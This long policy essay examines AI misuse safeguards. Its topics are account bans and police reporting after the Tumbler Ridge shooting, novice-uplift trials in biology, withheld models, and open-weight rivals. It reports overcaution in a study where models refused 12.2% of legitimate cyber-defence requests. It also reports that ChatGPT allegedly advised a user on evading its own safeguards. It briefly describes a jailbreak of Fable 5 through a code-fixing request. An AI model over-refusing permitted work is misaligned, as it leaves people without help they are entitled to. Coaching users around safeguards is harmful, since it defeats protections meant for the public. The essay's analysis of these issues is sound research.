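Much less is established about what ChatGPT told her. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two articles in the magazine Mother Jones, one of which relies on several unnamed sources. According to the articles, the chatbot advised her on how to get past its safeguards and helped her with a weapons-related project. None of this shows that she used the advice in the attack, or that she would not have attacked without it.

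The conversations may soon settle some of these questions. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California rejected OpenAI's request to keep all of them secret and ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. Their dates will matter as much as their content. If most of the troubling help came before June 2025, the ban came late but still removed some access, whereas if most of it came afterwards, the ban failed to stop it.

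### What a ban removes and what it leaves

OpenAI removed this user's account, but that only added friction to her use of ChatGPT. An account ban removes one login and any subscription attached to it. The banned person can still use the model by signing up with another email address, or switch to a rival chatbot or an open-weight model. The ban also does nothing about whatever made them want to hurt someone.

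That friction may be enough for other people. Someone who typed a violent message in anger, or to see how the chatbot would react, may take the ban as a warning and stop. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes bans partly as a way of making clear to users that they have crossed a line. The Tumbler Ridge user was determined enough to come back, but opening a second account takes very little determination. Nobody knows whether she would have persisted against a stronger barrier.

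### Recognising someone who returns

To keep a banned person out, a provider has to connect their new account with the old one. It can compare phone numbers, payment cards, devices and internet addresses, or look for conversations like those that led to the ban. But a free account needs no payment card, and a resold one is registered with somebody else's details. Relatives share computers, and a whole school may share an internet address, so strict matching would lock out people who had done nothing wrong. Comparing conversations works only if the person writes in much the same way again, and after a ban they have a reason to be more careful.

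OpenAI found the second account once it had a name to look for, so it evidently held enough information at that point to connect the account with her. Its software might not have been able to make the connection earlier. A name alone is a poor reason to block an account on a service with hundreds of millions of users, many of whom share a name with someone the company has banned.

Checking government ID at sign-up would close many of these gaps, and OpenAI already does this for security researchers who want access to sensitive abilities. But checking everyone's ID would turn away many legitimate users and attach legal names to conversations about illness, debt or marriage. A banned person could still go to a rival that didn't ask for ID. O'Leary instead promises better detection that prioritizes the highest-risk offenders. This seems sensible, because staff can check possible matches by hand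 if they are looking for only a few people.

### How often banned users return

This single case does not show how often banned users return. The public learned about the second account because of the killings, and banned users who give up attract no attention. OpenAI acknowledges on a page about child sexual exploitation that some people it has banned for illegal activity try to return with new accounts, but it does not say how many. No AI company appears to have published a figure.

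A provider that wanted to publish the share of banned users who return could count only the returns it detected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it bans 10,000 people in a year and catches 800 of them opening new accounts. If its system detects 80% of returns, then 1,000 people came back, or 10% of those banned. If it detects only 20%, then 4,000 came back, or 40%. The provider could estimate its detection rate by paying testers to get banned and then try to return. The estimate would still be rough, since testers may be better or worse at evasion than real users.

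### Losing sight of a dangerous user

While an account stays open, the provider can read each new message in light of earlier ones and see whether the user's plans are becoming more specific. After a ban, the provider can no longer monitor the user this way. If the user moves to a rival company, that company starts with no history, and if they run an open-weight model on their own computer, no company sees their messages.

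OpenAI still had the banned user's new conversations on its own service, but it did not know that they came from someone it had already banned. Any reviewer who came across the second account would not have known about the ban, and a question that looks like idle curiosity from a new user may look quite different from someone with that record. The ban therefore made monitoring less effective without ending her access to the model.

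Leaving the first account open would have kept the record in one place, but it would also have let someone whose requests had already worried staff keep using the model. Monitoring the account would have helped only if somebody acted on what they saw. With the same threshold for telling the police, OpenAI might have read more messages and still reported nothing.

As a compromise, a provider could keep the account open, refuse far more requests and have staff review the conversations regularly. British police did something comparable with their decoy booters, which attracted would-be customers without selling them any attacks. However, a user who met constant refusals would probably leave. If the provider concealed the arrangement, it would be running covert surveillance, mostly of people who had committed no crime. That is hard to justify for long unless the police are involved, in which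 case the provider might as well have reported the user to begin with.

### Telling the police

Reporting a user to the police targets the person and doesn't change the tool, so it is neither friction nor removal. A company can both report and ban a user. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, concedes that in hindsight a report would have been more useful than the ban, although he opposes making companies report more.

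It is uncertain whether a report to the police would have prevented the attack. British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that one telephone call could have done so. But according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, the authorities had been in contact with the attacker several times before the attack, and she had been in custody under the Mental Health Act more than once. A warning from OpenAI might have led officers who already knew her to look again, or they might have filed it without acting. The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so any police response would have needed a lasting effect to prevent it.

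OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for reporting users. In her letter of 26 February 2026, O'Leary writes that the company revised them "several months ago" with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers can now report a user who never mentions a target, a method or a time, if they see a risk of imminent violence. She writes that under these criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

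OpenAI did not say when the new criteria took effect, even after repeated questions from journalists, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The date matters because, if OpenAI changed its criteria before the attack, it could have used them to recheck accounts it had recently banned, including the shooter's. In March 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for a similar review, covering every message the company had flagged in the past year, Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

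### How low the threshold should be

With a lower threshold for reporting accounts to the police, reviewers catch more dangerous people but also report more harmless ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they examine 10,000 accounts with violent content, and that ten belong to people who will attack someone. With a high threshold, they report 50 accounts, including three of the ten. With a lower one, they report 1,000, including eight of the ten. They identify five more attackers, but they also report 945 more people who would have hurt nobody. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the police respond. A short conversation with each person might be acceptable, but 945 armed visits would not be.

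As well as mistaken reports, Geist fears that a duty to report chatbot conversations would spread to emails, text messages and stored documents, because technology companies handle almost everything people write. He would begin by requiring companies to publish their standards for reporting users and the number of reports they make each year. These figures would also help outsiders judge how strict a threshold is in practice, which they can't do now.

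Another drawback is that people who know a chatbot may report them might stop confiding in it. Some would be distressed people whom the chatbot could have directed to help. Others would be determined users who switch to an open-weight model, where nobody can report them. A well-publicised duty to report could therefore work best against people who do not think about being reported, who may include many who write while angry or unwell.

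On the other side, Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, argues that companies should not set their own thresholds when they face no penalty for getting them wrong. Canadian law requires banks to flag transactions linked to money laundering, and health professionals have a duty to report patients who pose a serious threat, but no law requires anything comparable of AI companies. The comparison supports having some legal standard but does not settle what it should be. A doctor has met the patient, whereas an OpenAI reviewer sees only text and may not know whether it describes a plan, a novel or a fantasy. Giansante mentions discussions about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone contacts the police, which would take the decision away from the company without sending every doubtful case to an officer.

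Giansante also criticises a proposal from two local chambers of commerce to bar children under 16 from AI tools. The rule would not have applied to the Tumbler Ridge user, who was 18 at the time of the attack and already over 16 when OpenAI banned her.

### Canada's response

Federal ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa in February 2026 and threatened to legislate if it did not change its practices. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national minimum threshold for reporting users to the police. In June the government introduced Bill C-34, which would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. It would also establish crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the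 province wanted. In September she also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

The province's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June, after OpenAI did not provide information that the office requested in February. The investigation covers how ChatGPT used personal information in its responses and whether those responses could influence behaviour. In September the commissioner ordered the company to hand over documents, and OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, as The Canadian Press reports in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). No public inquiry or inquest appears to have reported findings by early December 2026.

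### The lawsuits

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town in a letter that he is "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police, but in court OpenAI denies that it had any duty to do so. It faces 41 lawsuits in California from victims' families, survivors, the province and the local school district. Witnesses announced 30 of them in September, after mediation ended. Eby blamed OpenAI for abandoning the mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

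In November OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 cases. McIntyre reports that they argued the American constitution protects conversations with a chatbot just as it protects books and video games. One plaintiff, whose wife died in the attack, relies on a California case that made psychotherapists responsible for protecting people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor its chatbot is a licensed psychotherapist.

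No court had ruled on OpenAI's liability by 5 December 2026. If the judge accepts a duty to warn, a company that considers a user dangerous and tells nobody will run a legal risk, whether it bans the user or leaves the account open to keep watching. Companies would then have a strong incentive to report more people, including many who pose no danger.

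## What AI help gives novices in biology, and whether safeguards stop it

The Tumbler Ridge case concerned one dangerous person among hundreds of millions of users. Biology poses the same problem, but one person who released a dangerous pathogen could kill far more people than someone with a gun.

Casual misuse matters much less in biology than it did with Grok. Someone who asks a chatbot a forbidden question about viruses out of curiosity, and gives up when it refuses, would almost certainly never have made anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people ask such questions in a year and ten of them intend to act on the answers. Each of the ten has a 1% chance of success using web search and a 3% chance using an unrestricted AI model. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 10% without AI and 26% with it. Stopping all 9,990 curious people would leave the 26% unchanged,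 but limiting three of the ten to web search would lower it to about 22%.

The case for safeguards in biology therefore depends mostly on people who are determined but unskilled. Two trials published in February 2026 measured how much AI helps novices but provide much less evidence about safeguards.

### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of difficult computer-based tasks. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions, alternating between web search alone and web search with AI. The other 47 could program, and most completed a single coding task, either with AI or with web search alone. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those with AI could consult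 several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) as those without it. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.4 times as high.

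Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert scores. On questions about solving problems in virology experiments, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The AI models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of the models.

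### What the 89.6% figure measures

According to the paper's abstract, 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite safeguards, but nobody asked them about this directly. After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone, with optional prompts such as when the AI had been unhelpful or frustrating. A language model labelled these notes and marked 10.4% of participants as having trouble with refusals or safety filters, and the 89.6% are the rest. The published percentages fit a total of 77 rather than 57, so some people may be counted more than once.

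The 89.6% would include anyone who was refused, switched to another model and didn't mention it. It would also include anyone whose questions never triggered a safeguard, which was probably common because many of the tasks were exam-style questions about laboratory technique. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under a stricter safety designation. The 89.6% figure is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 safeguards seldom hindered people working on test questions, but weak evidence about whether they would hinder someone seeking help with a real weapon.

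The safeguards did block some requests. When the researchers gave the longest virology task directly to four models, two refused most or all of the prompts. This was also the only task on which novices with AI did no better than those without it, scoring 53% compared with 58%. Zhang and colleagues think this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, which left less for AI to add. That is plausible, especially as participants could switch to models that did not refuse, but refusals may have contributed.

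### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the web, and 76 to use the web alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts.

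All participants received safety training and a four-hour lesson on using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. They had to find suitable methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Together, the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk substitutes. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

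Participants in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured what AI could add with few safeguards in place, and it provides no evidence about what the classifiers would have stopped.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

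| Task | AI and web | Web only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core task) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core task) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core task) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The last row shows the trial's main measure. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. No difference on a single task was significant either, though the one for growing cells came close (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded at it about six days sooner. The AI group also got further through the steps of each task. In an unplanned analysis that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

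The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. The researchers had expected 19% of the web group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them.

No safeguard on an AI model could have stopped the five people who succeeded using only the web. They were still far from being able to make a weapon, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to combine the steps into one project.

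### Why the results differ

The gap is more likely due to the tasks than to the models. Differences between the models cannot explain much of it, because both trials used mid-2025 models from the same three companies. A person can write a correct answer without fully understanding it, but growing cells also takes practice and the ability to see when something has gone wrong. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

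Novices also used the AI unevenly. In the laboratory, 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture, although one might have helped diagnose a problem. However, people who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

Bad advice from the models was another cause. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before any physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many had requested several pieces and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces and method in their final attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%)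 succeeded, whereas the success rate would have been 21% if calculated from the original 56.

This weakens the argument that novices will fail for lack of manual skill, however good AI becomes. But the 41% is an upper estimate of how often a typical novice would succeed with correct advice, because people who chose correctly may have been more capable in the laboratory. The web group succeeded about as often as the AI group on this task, so the AI's mistakes may have cancelled out its help.

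Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter misusers better than refusals, because a determined user who is refused will know to look elsewhere. The mistakes in the laboratory trial had a similar effect by accident. But deliberately giving misleading answers would also waste the time of legitimate scientists whom a filter flagged by mistake, and give everyone else a reason to distrust the model.

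### What newer models change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) add that people can learn basic laboratory techniques within weeks, and that only expert judgment takes years. Hong and colleagues' results partly support this. More than half of the web group learned to grow cells within eight weeks, but very few people in either group mastered all three core tasks.

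The newest models still make mistakes that a novice might not notice. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests whether models can plan a common type of DNA experiment from start to finish, reports a 27% pass rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on developing complete protocols. Given ten attempts at each problem, the model still failed 14 of 50. Most failures came from errors that an experienced biologist would routinely catch, rather than from missing basic knowledge. These results are compatible with the findings of Rodriguez and colleagues, since choosing the right pieces from a short list is easier than planning a whole experiment.

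AI developers now consider the risk more serious than the 2025 laboratory results alone would suggest. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model to develop chemical or biological weapons. By September, Anthropic was more definite. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the underlying model as able to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but unable to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

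These are a developer's judgments about its own product, not results from a trial like Hong and colleagues'. An outside review by MCNAIR urged Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants and get independent risk assessments. Other companies have so far offered little more evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether its model helps a novice plan an attack better than the Chinese model Kimi K3 does. The result was not statistically significant, and the trial involved no laboratory work. The company's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

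Automation could also reduce the manual skill required. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments and operate the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed some of its failures. Its developers have not shown that a novice could use it for dangerous work.

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with models from late 2026. In a personal post on the website of METR (2026), an evaluation organisation, a senior author on Hong and colleagues' trial proposes running such trials about twice a year. Companies released four new leading models during that trial. The researcher accepts that a gap between a model's release and the next trial may be tolerable if the company can still tighten the safeguards, but not if the release is irreversible. The researcher also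 urges companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters probably take months to build.

Safeguards have changed since 2025 too. Zhang and colleagues' participants did not face a filter as strict as the one Anthropic launched with Fable 5, which blocked almost all biology questions. But strict filters do not help much if another model will answer. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on the blog bede.im, describes asking several models a legitimate question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, while all the open-weight models answered, and an expert graded two of their answers above the older Claude Opus 5's. This was a single harmless question, so it does not show that those models would give equally good help with a weapon.

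### A trial that would measure deterrence

Neither trial measured whether safeguards deter anyone. Both teams paid volunteers by the hour to do legitimate work, and Hong and colleagues' participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. An unpaid casual user might have left in the first week. A determined misuser might continue for much longer than eight weeks but, unlike the volunteers, would have to worry about the police.

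To measure deterrence, researchers would need people to meet real refusals while attempting something harmless. An AI company could set up a version of its model that treats an innocent but difficult skill, such as making a particular cheese, as a forbidden subject. The researchers would then randomly assign volunteers to one of four groups:

- web search only
- web search and the model without safeguards
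- web search and the model with safeguards
- web search, the model with safeguards, and any other AI model they can find

Everyone would keep their basic pay if they quit, and those who succeeded would win a prize. The researchers could randomly offer some people a small prize and others a large one, to imitate casual and determined users. They could also recruit experienced cheesemakers to see how the safeguards affect skilled people. The researchers would record who gave up after a refusal, who reworded the request and who switched to another model.

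Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of participants succeed with web search, 30% with the unguarded model and 15% with the guarded one. The model then adds 20 percentage points, and its safeguards remove 15 of them, or three quarters. If 25% succeed with the guarded model when they can also use other models, the safeguards remove only 5 of the 20 points, or one quarter, because some people switch to the other models (displacement). For biology, the results for unskilled people offered the large prize would matter most.

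The trial would need to be large unless the task were fairly easy. At the success rates in Hong and colleagues' web group, detecting a doubling with 80% probability would take about 300 people per group, four times as many as they had. Their trial cost $1.9 million, according to the post on METR's website, though much of that went to setup and would not grow with the number of participants.

Volunteers working for a prize are also a poor substitute for attackers. Someone who wants to kill people may persist long after a volunteer would decide that the money was not worth it, and volunteers would know that asking a forbidden question could not get them into trouble. The trial could estimate how much time safeguards add to a novice's work, which Clymer and colleagues' risk formula requires, but not how many people would attempt an attack. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters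 and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives one indication of how much that distinction matters. Forecasters in the study associated a future finding of fivefold uplift in the laboratory with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

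## Withholding the model itself: restricted releases and open-weight rivals

A developer that does not trust its safeguards can withhold a model from the public. This stops all users, however skilled or determined, but only until someone else offers an equally good model. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government each withheld leading models, mainly because they were worried about cyberattacks. None of these restrictions kept the public waiting more than three months.

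### One model under two names

Anthropic at first offered a Mythos model only to a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company changed course in less than three months. On 9 June 2026, the company released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

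Anthropic still divides its strongest model this way. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of its apps pass flagged cybersecurity questions to the older Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5.

Keeping Mythos from the public works only as long as Fable's filters hold, since anyone who got past them would be using the same model. To make the filters harder to get past, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that it believes are harmless, so a jailbreak that gets only slightly past a filter reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic judged that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June was this minor.

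### Nineteen days without the newest models

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from supplying Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, while its weaker models stayed online.

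The order followed the Amazon researchers' report that they had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, and officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, developers could release almost nothing new, but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

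The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests. Fable 5 was removed for 19 days, and the filter continued to add friction after the model returned.

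The withdrawal probably did little to counter the jailbreak that prompted it, because weaker models that stayed online could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. The government may have worried more broadly that someone would soon find a jailbreak exposing all of the model's hacking abilities. A withdrawal would have guarded against that while it lasted, but it also took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it for defence. Some American organisations regained access on 26 June, but four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones.

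### OpenAI's two-week preview

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reports that on 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 partners access to Sol, the most powerful version of its next model, GPT-5.6, before the public had it. OpenAI said it was limiting the release at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. It planned to keep testing the model during the preview. OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and developers.

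The general release came on 9 July, after a 13-day delay that Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026) attributes to the government's cybersecurity concerns. Two weeks gives partners very little time to repair their software, but it may be enough to find a jailbreak that the company's own testers missed. OpenAI could then strengthen its filters before millions of people had access.

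### Defenders whom the safeguards refuse

Withholding a model denies it to defenders as well as attackers, and refusals do the same on a smaller scale. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 conversations with AI models from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 291 of the requests (12.2%), though all were legitimate. They refused 43.8% of requests about making a system more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading activity logs.

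The researchers tested models from 2024, so the refusal rates are out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. The refusals include vague answers without usable detail. The study covers only single exchanges, so it does not show how often a student got help by asking again.

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. Since the overall refusal rate was 12.2%, only about 5% of requests can have contained such words, and the words can explain only about 13% of refusals. The models seem to have reacted mostly to the general meaning of a request, which also predicted refusals much better than the listed words did.

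The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students indicated they had permission by mentioning the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues reworded refused requests to leave out the claim of permission, the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that drop may be chance, since a model may answer a request it refused before. Still, it makes sense for models to give such claims little weight, because an attacker can type "I'm on the blue team" as easily as a defender can.

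Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage because attackers can use jailbreaks or unguarded models to avoid this friction entirely. The study did not test attackers, and complaints on cybercrime forums about jailbreaks that soon stop working suggest that attackers do face some friction. But they can switch tools more freely than a security team whose employer has approved only one.

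### Proof of identity and purpose

A company can rely more on a claim of permission if it checks the claim outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes how security professionals can apply for looser safeguards on several models, including Mythos. As of October 2026 it has three levels:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | What they must show | Target time for a decision |
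|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of their security work | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also evidence of expertise or an established security programme, such as certifications or accreditation | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer |
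| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test such systems; the US government helps review applications | None |

The lowest level covers much of the work that the students were doing. The aim is to keep the filter strict for strangers while exempting people with a legitimate purpose. Under Anderljung and Hazell's formula, the hypothetical broad filter that caught 90% of misuses and 30% of legitimate uses scored 0.3, well below the break-even score of 1. If identity checks exempted nine tenths of the legitimate uses it had blocked, the filter would catch only 3% of legitimate uses and score 0.1 × 30 = 3. This assumes that no misuser passes the check and that applying is no burden.

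Applying takes effort, and the model may still refuse requests from approved users. The programme excludes people on Anthropic's free plan, and independent testers cannot get Red Team access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised credential must have registered at least a year ago and employ at least two certified testers. Some of the people the programme turns away will be competent professionals, who may use an open-weight model instead.

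A check on someone's identity and job also cannot show what they will do later, so Anthropic monitors approved users and forbids some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, at every level. To limit the use of stolen access, it requires organisations in the programme to replace their API keys at least every seven days. Some ShinyHunters affiliates had used a victim's key for about three weeks. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest level will no longer allow long-lived keys.

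### How far behind open-weight models are

None of these checks apply to open-weight models, which their makers cannot recall and whose safeguards are easier to remove. The best of them trail the best closed models by some months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the average lag since 2023 had been about three months, based on a score that combines many benchmarks. In 2024 it had estimated about a year using different measures, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. Both estimates predate the leading models of 2026.

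An average across general benchmarks may not apply to a particular dangerous ability. The open-weight Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the flaws in the Amazon test, but Anthropic says those flaws were relatively simple and that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. The test therefore does not show that Kimi had caught up with Mythos.

### What a delay buys

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time lag between leading models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

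An invented example shows how much depends on what defenders fix before an open-weight model catches up. A withheld model finds 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with access to it fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month. If an open-weight model catches up after *n* months, attackers can then find the 10,000 × 0.8ⁿ flaws that are left. The last column assumes that 3,000 of the flaws are in old equipment that nobody updates.

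| Delay | Flaws left if defenders do nothing | Flaws left if they fix 20% a month | The same, with 3,000 flaws that nobody fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10,000 | 5,120 | 6,584 |
| 6 months | 10,000 | 2,621 | 4,835 |
| 12 months | 10,000 | 687 | 3,481 |

If defenders do nothing, the delay still prevents some attacks while it lasts, but attackers eventually find as many flaws as they would have without it. If defenders use the model during the delay, they remove about half the flaws in three months and 93% in a year. With the old equipment included, more than a third of the flaws remain even after a year. At the same rate, a preview as short as GPT-5.6's would remove about 9%, and only if the partners with access could fix the software.

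A company can also lengthen the buffer by forecasting a dangerous ability before any of its models has it. Three months' warning would double a three-month buffer for any preparation that does not require the model. Toner suggests training critical infrastructure operators, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She wrote that the buffer period for biology had already begun, because companies could foresee models that would help novices make known pathogens. The later laboratory trial found no clear gain from mid-2025 models, so defenders may have had more time than she feared.

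### Removing knowledge from the training data

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of an open-weight model instead of withholding the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For some of the models, they first used software to find and remove training data relevant to biological weapons. These models knew much less about the subject than the others but performed as well on unrelated tasks.

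The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them further on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of material that had been filtered out. By the researchers' measure, filtering held up more than ten times as well as existing safeguards that developers add after training.

The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could do this, for example when a search tool had retrieved the material. Filtering therefore hinders people who do not know what to look for the most. A skilled user who already has the right papers could still ask the model to explain them.

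The study also measured the models' knowledge with questions that stand in for weapons knowledge. It did not test whether the models would help a person do more in a laboratory. Because the test used small models, it cannot rule out that larger ones might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology that remains in the training data. The method looks less promising for cybersecurity, because finding a flaw in code takes much the same knowledge as writing good code. It also does nothing about models that are already public or developers who choose not to filter.

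### The argument over nonproliferation

Toner is replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argue for a lasting effort to keep catastrophically dangerous AI from terrorists and other malicious users. They propose tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and strengthening safeguards. Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them, but she disagrees that preventing access is the right way to deal with the danger beyond a couple of years.

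Her reason is that the cost of building a model with a given level of ability falls quickly. A government that wants to track the most advanced models can watch the few companies able to afford enormous computing clusters. But helping a novice attack a power grid requires a fixed level of ability, and each year more people can afford a model that reaches it. Toner says that something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

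Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. At first inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive while stopping fewer people. She accepts short delays and welcomes the current practice of keeping leading models private for a while, but she objects to making permanent denial the main defence.

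Supporters of restriction respond to the falling cost by arguing that defenders could always use the newest models against attackers who have older ones, for instance to find flaws first or develop vaccines against engineered viruses. Toner thinks this can work in some cases, but she sees it as one way to use the buffer, not a reason to restrict access indefinitely. A better model also does not repair old equipment by itself, as the 3,000 unfixed flaws in the example illustrate.

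They can also point out that some defences take longer to build than any likely buffer, and that a single successful biological attack could kill millions of people. On this view, a restriction that keeps out most potential attackers is worth having even if it weakens every year. Toner concedes much of this. She says adaptation might fail if AI advances very fast or if several threats arrive together, and that her argument does not apply to the risk of AI systems escaping human control. But these points justify a longer delay more than a permanent ban, because they offer no way to keep the ability scarce once building it is cheap.

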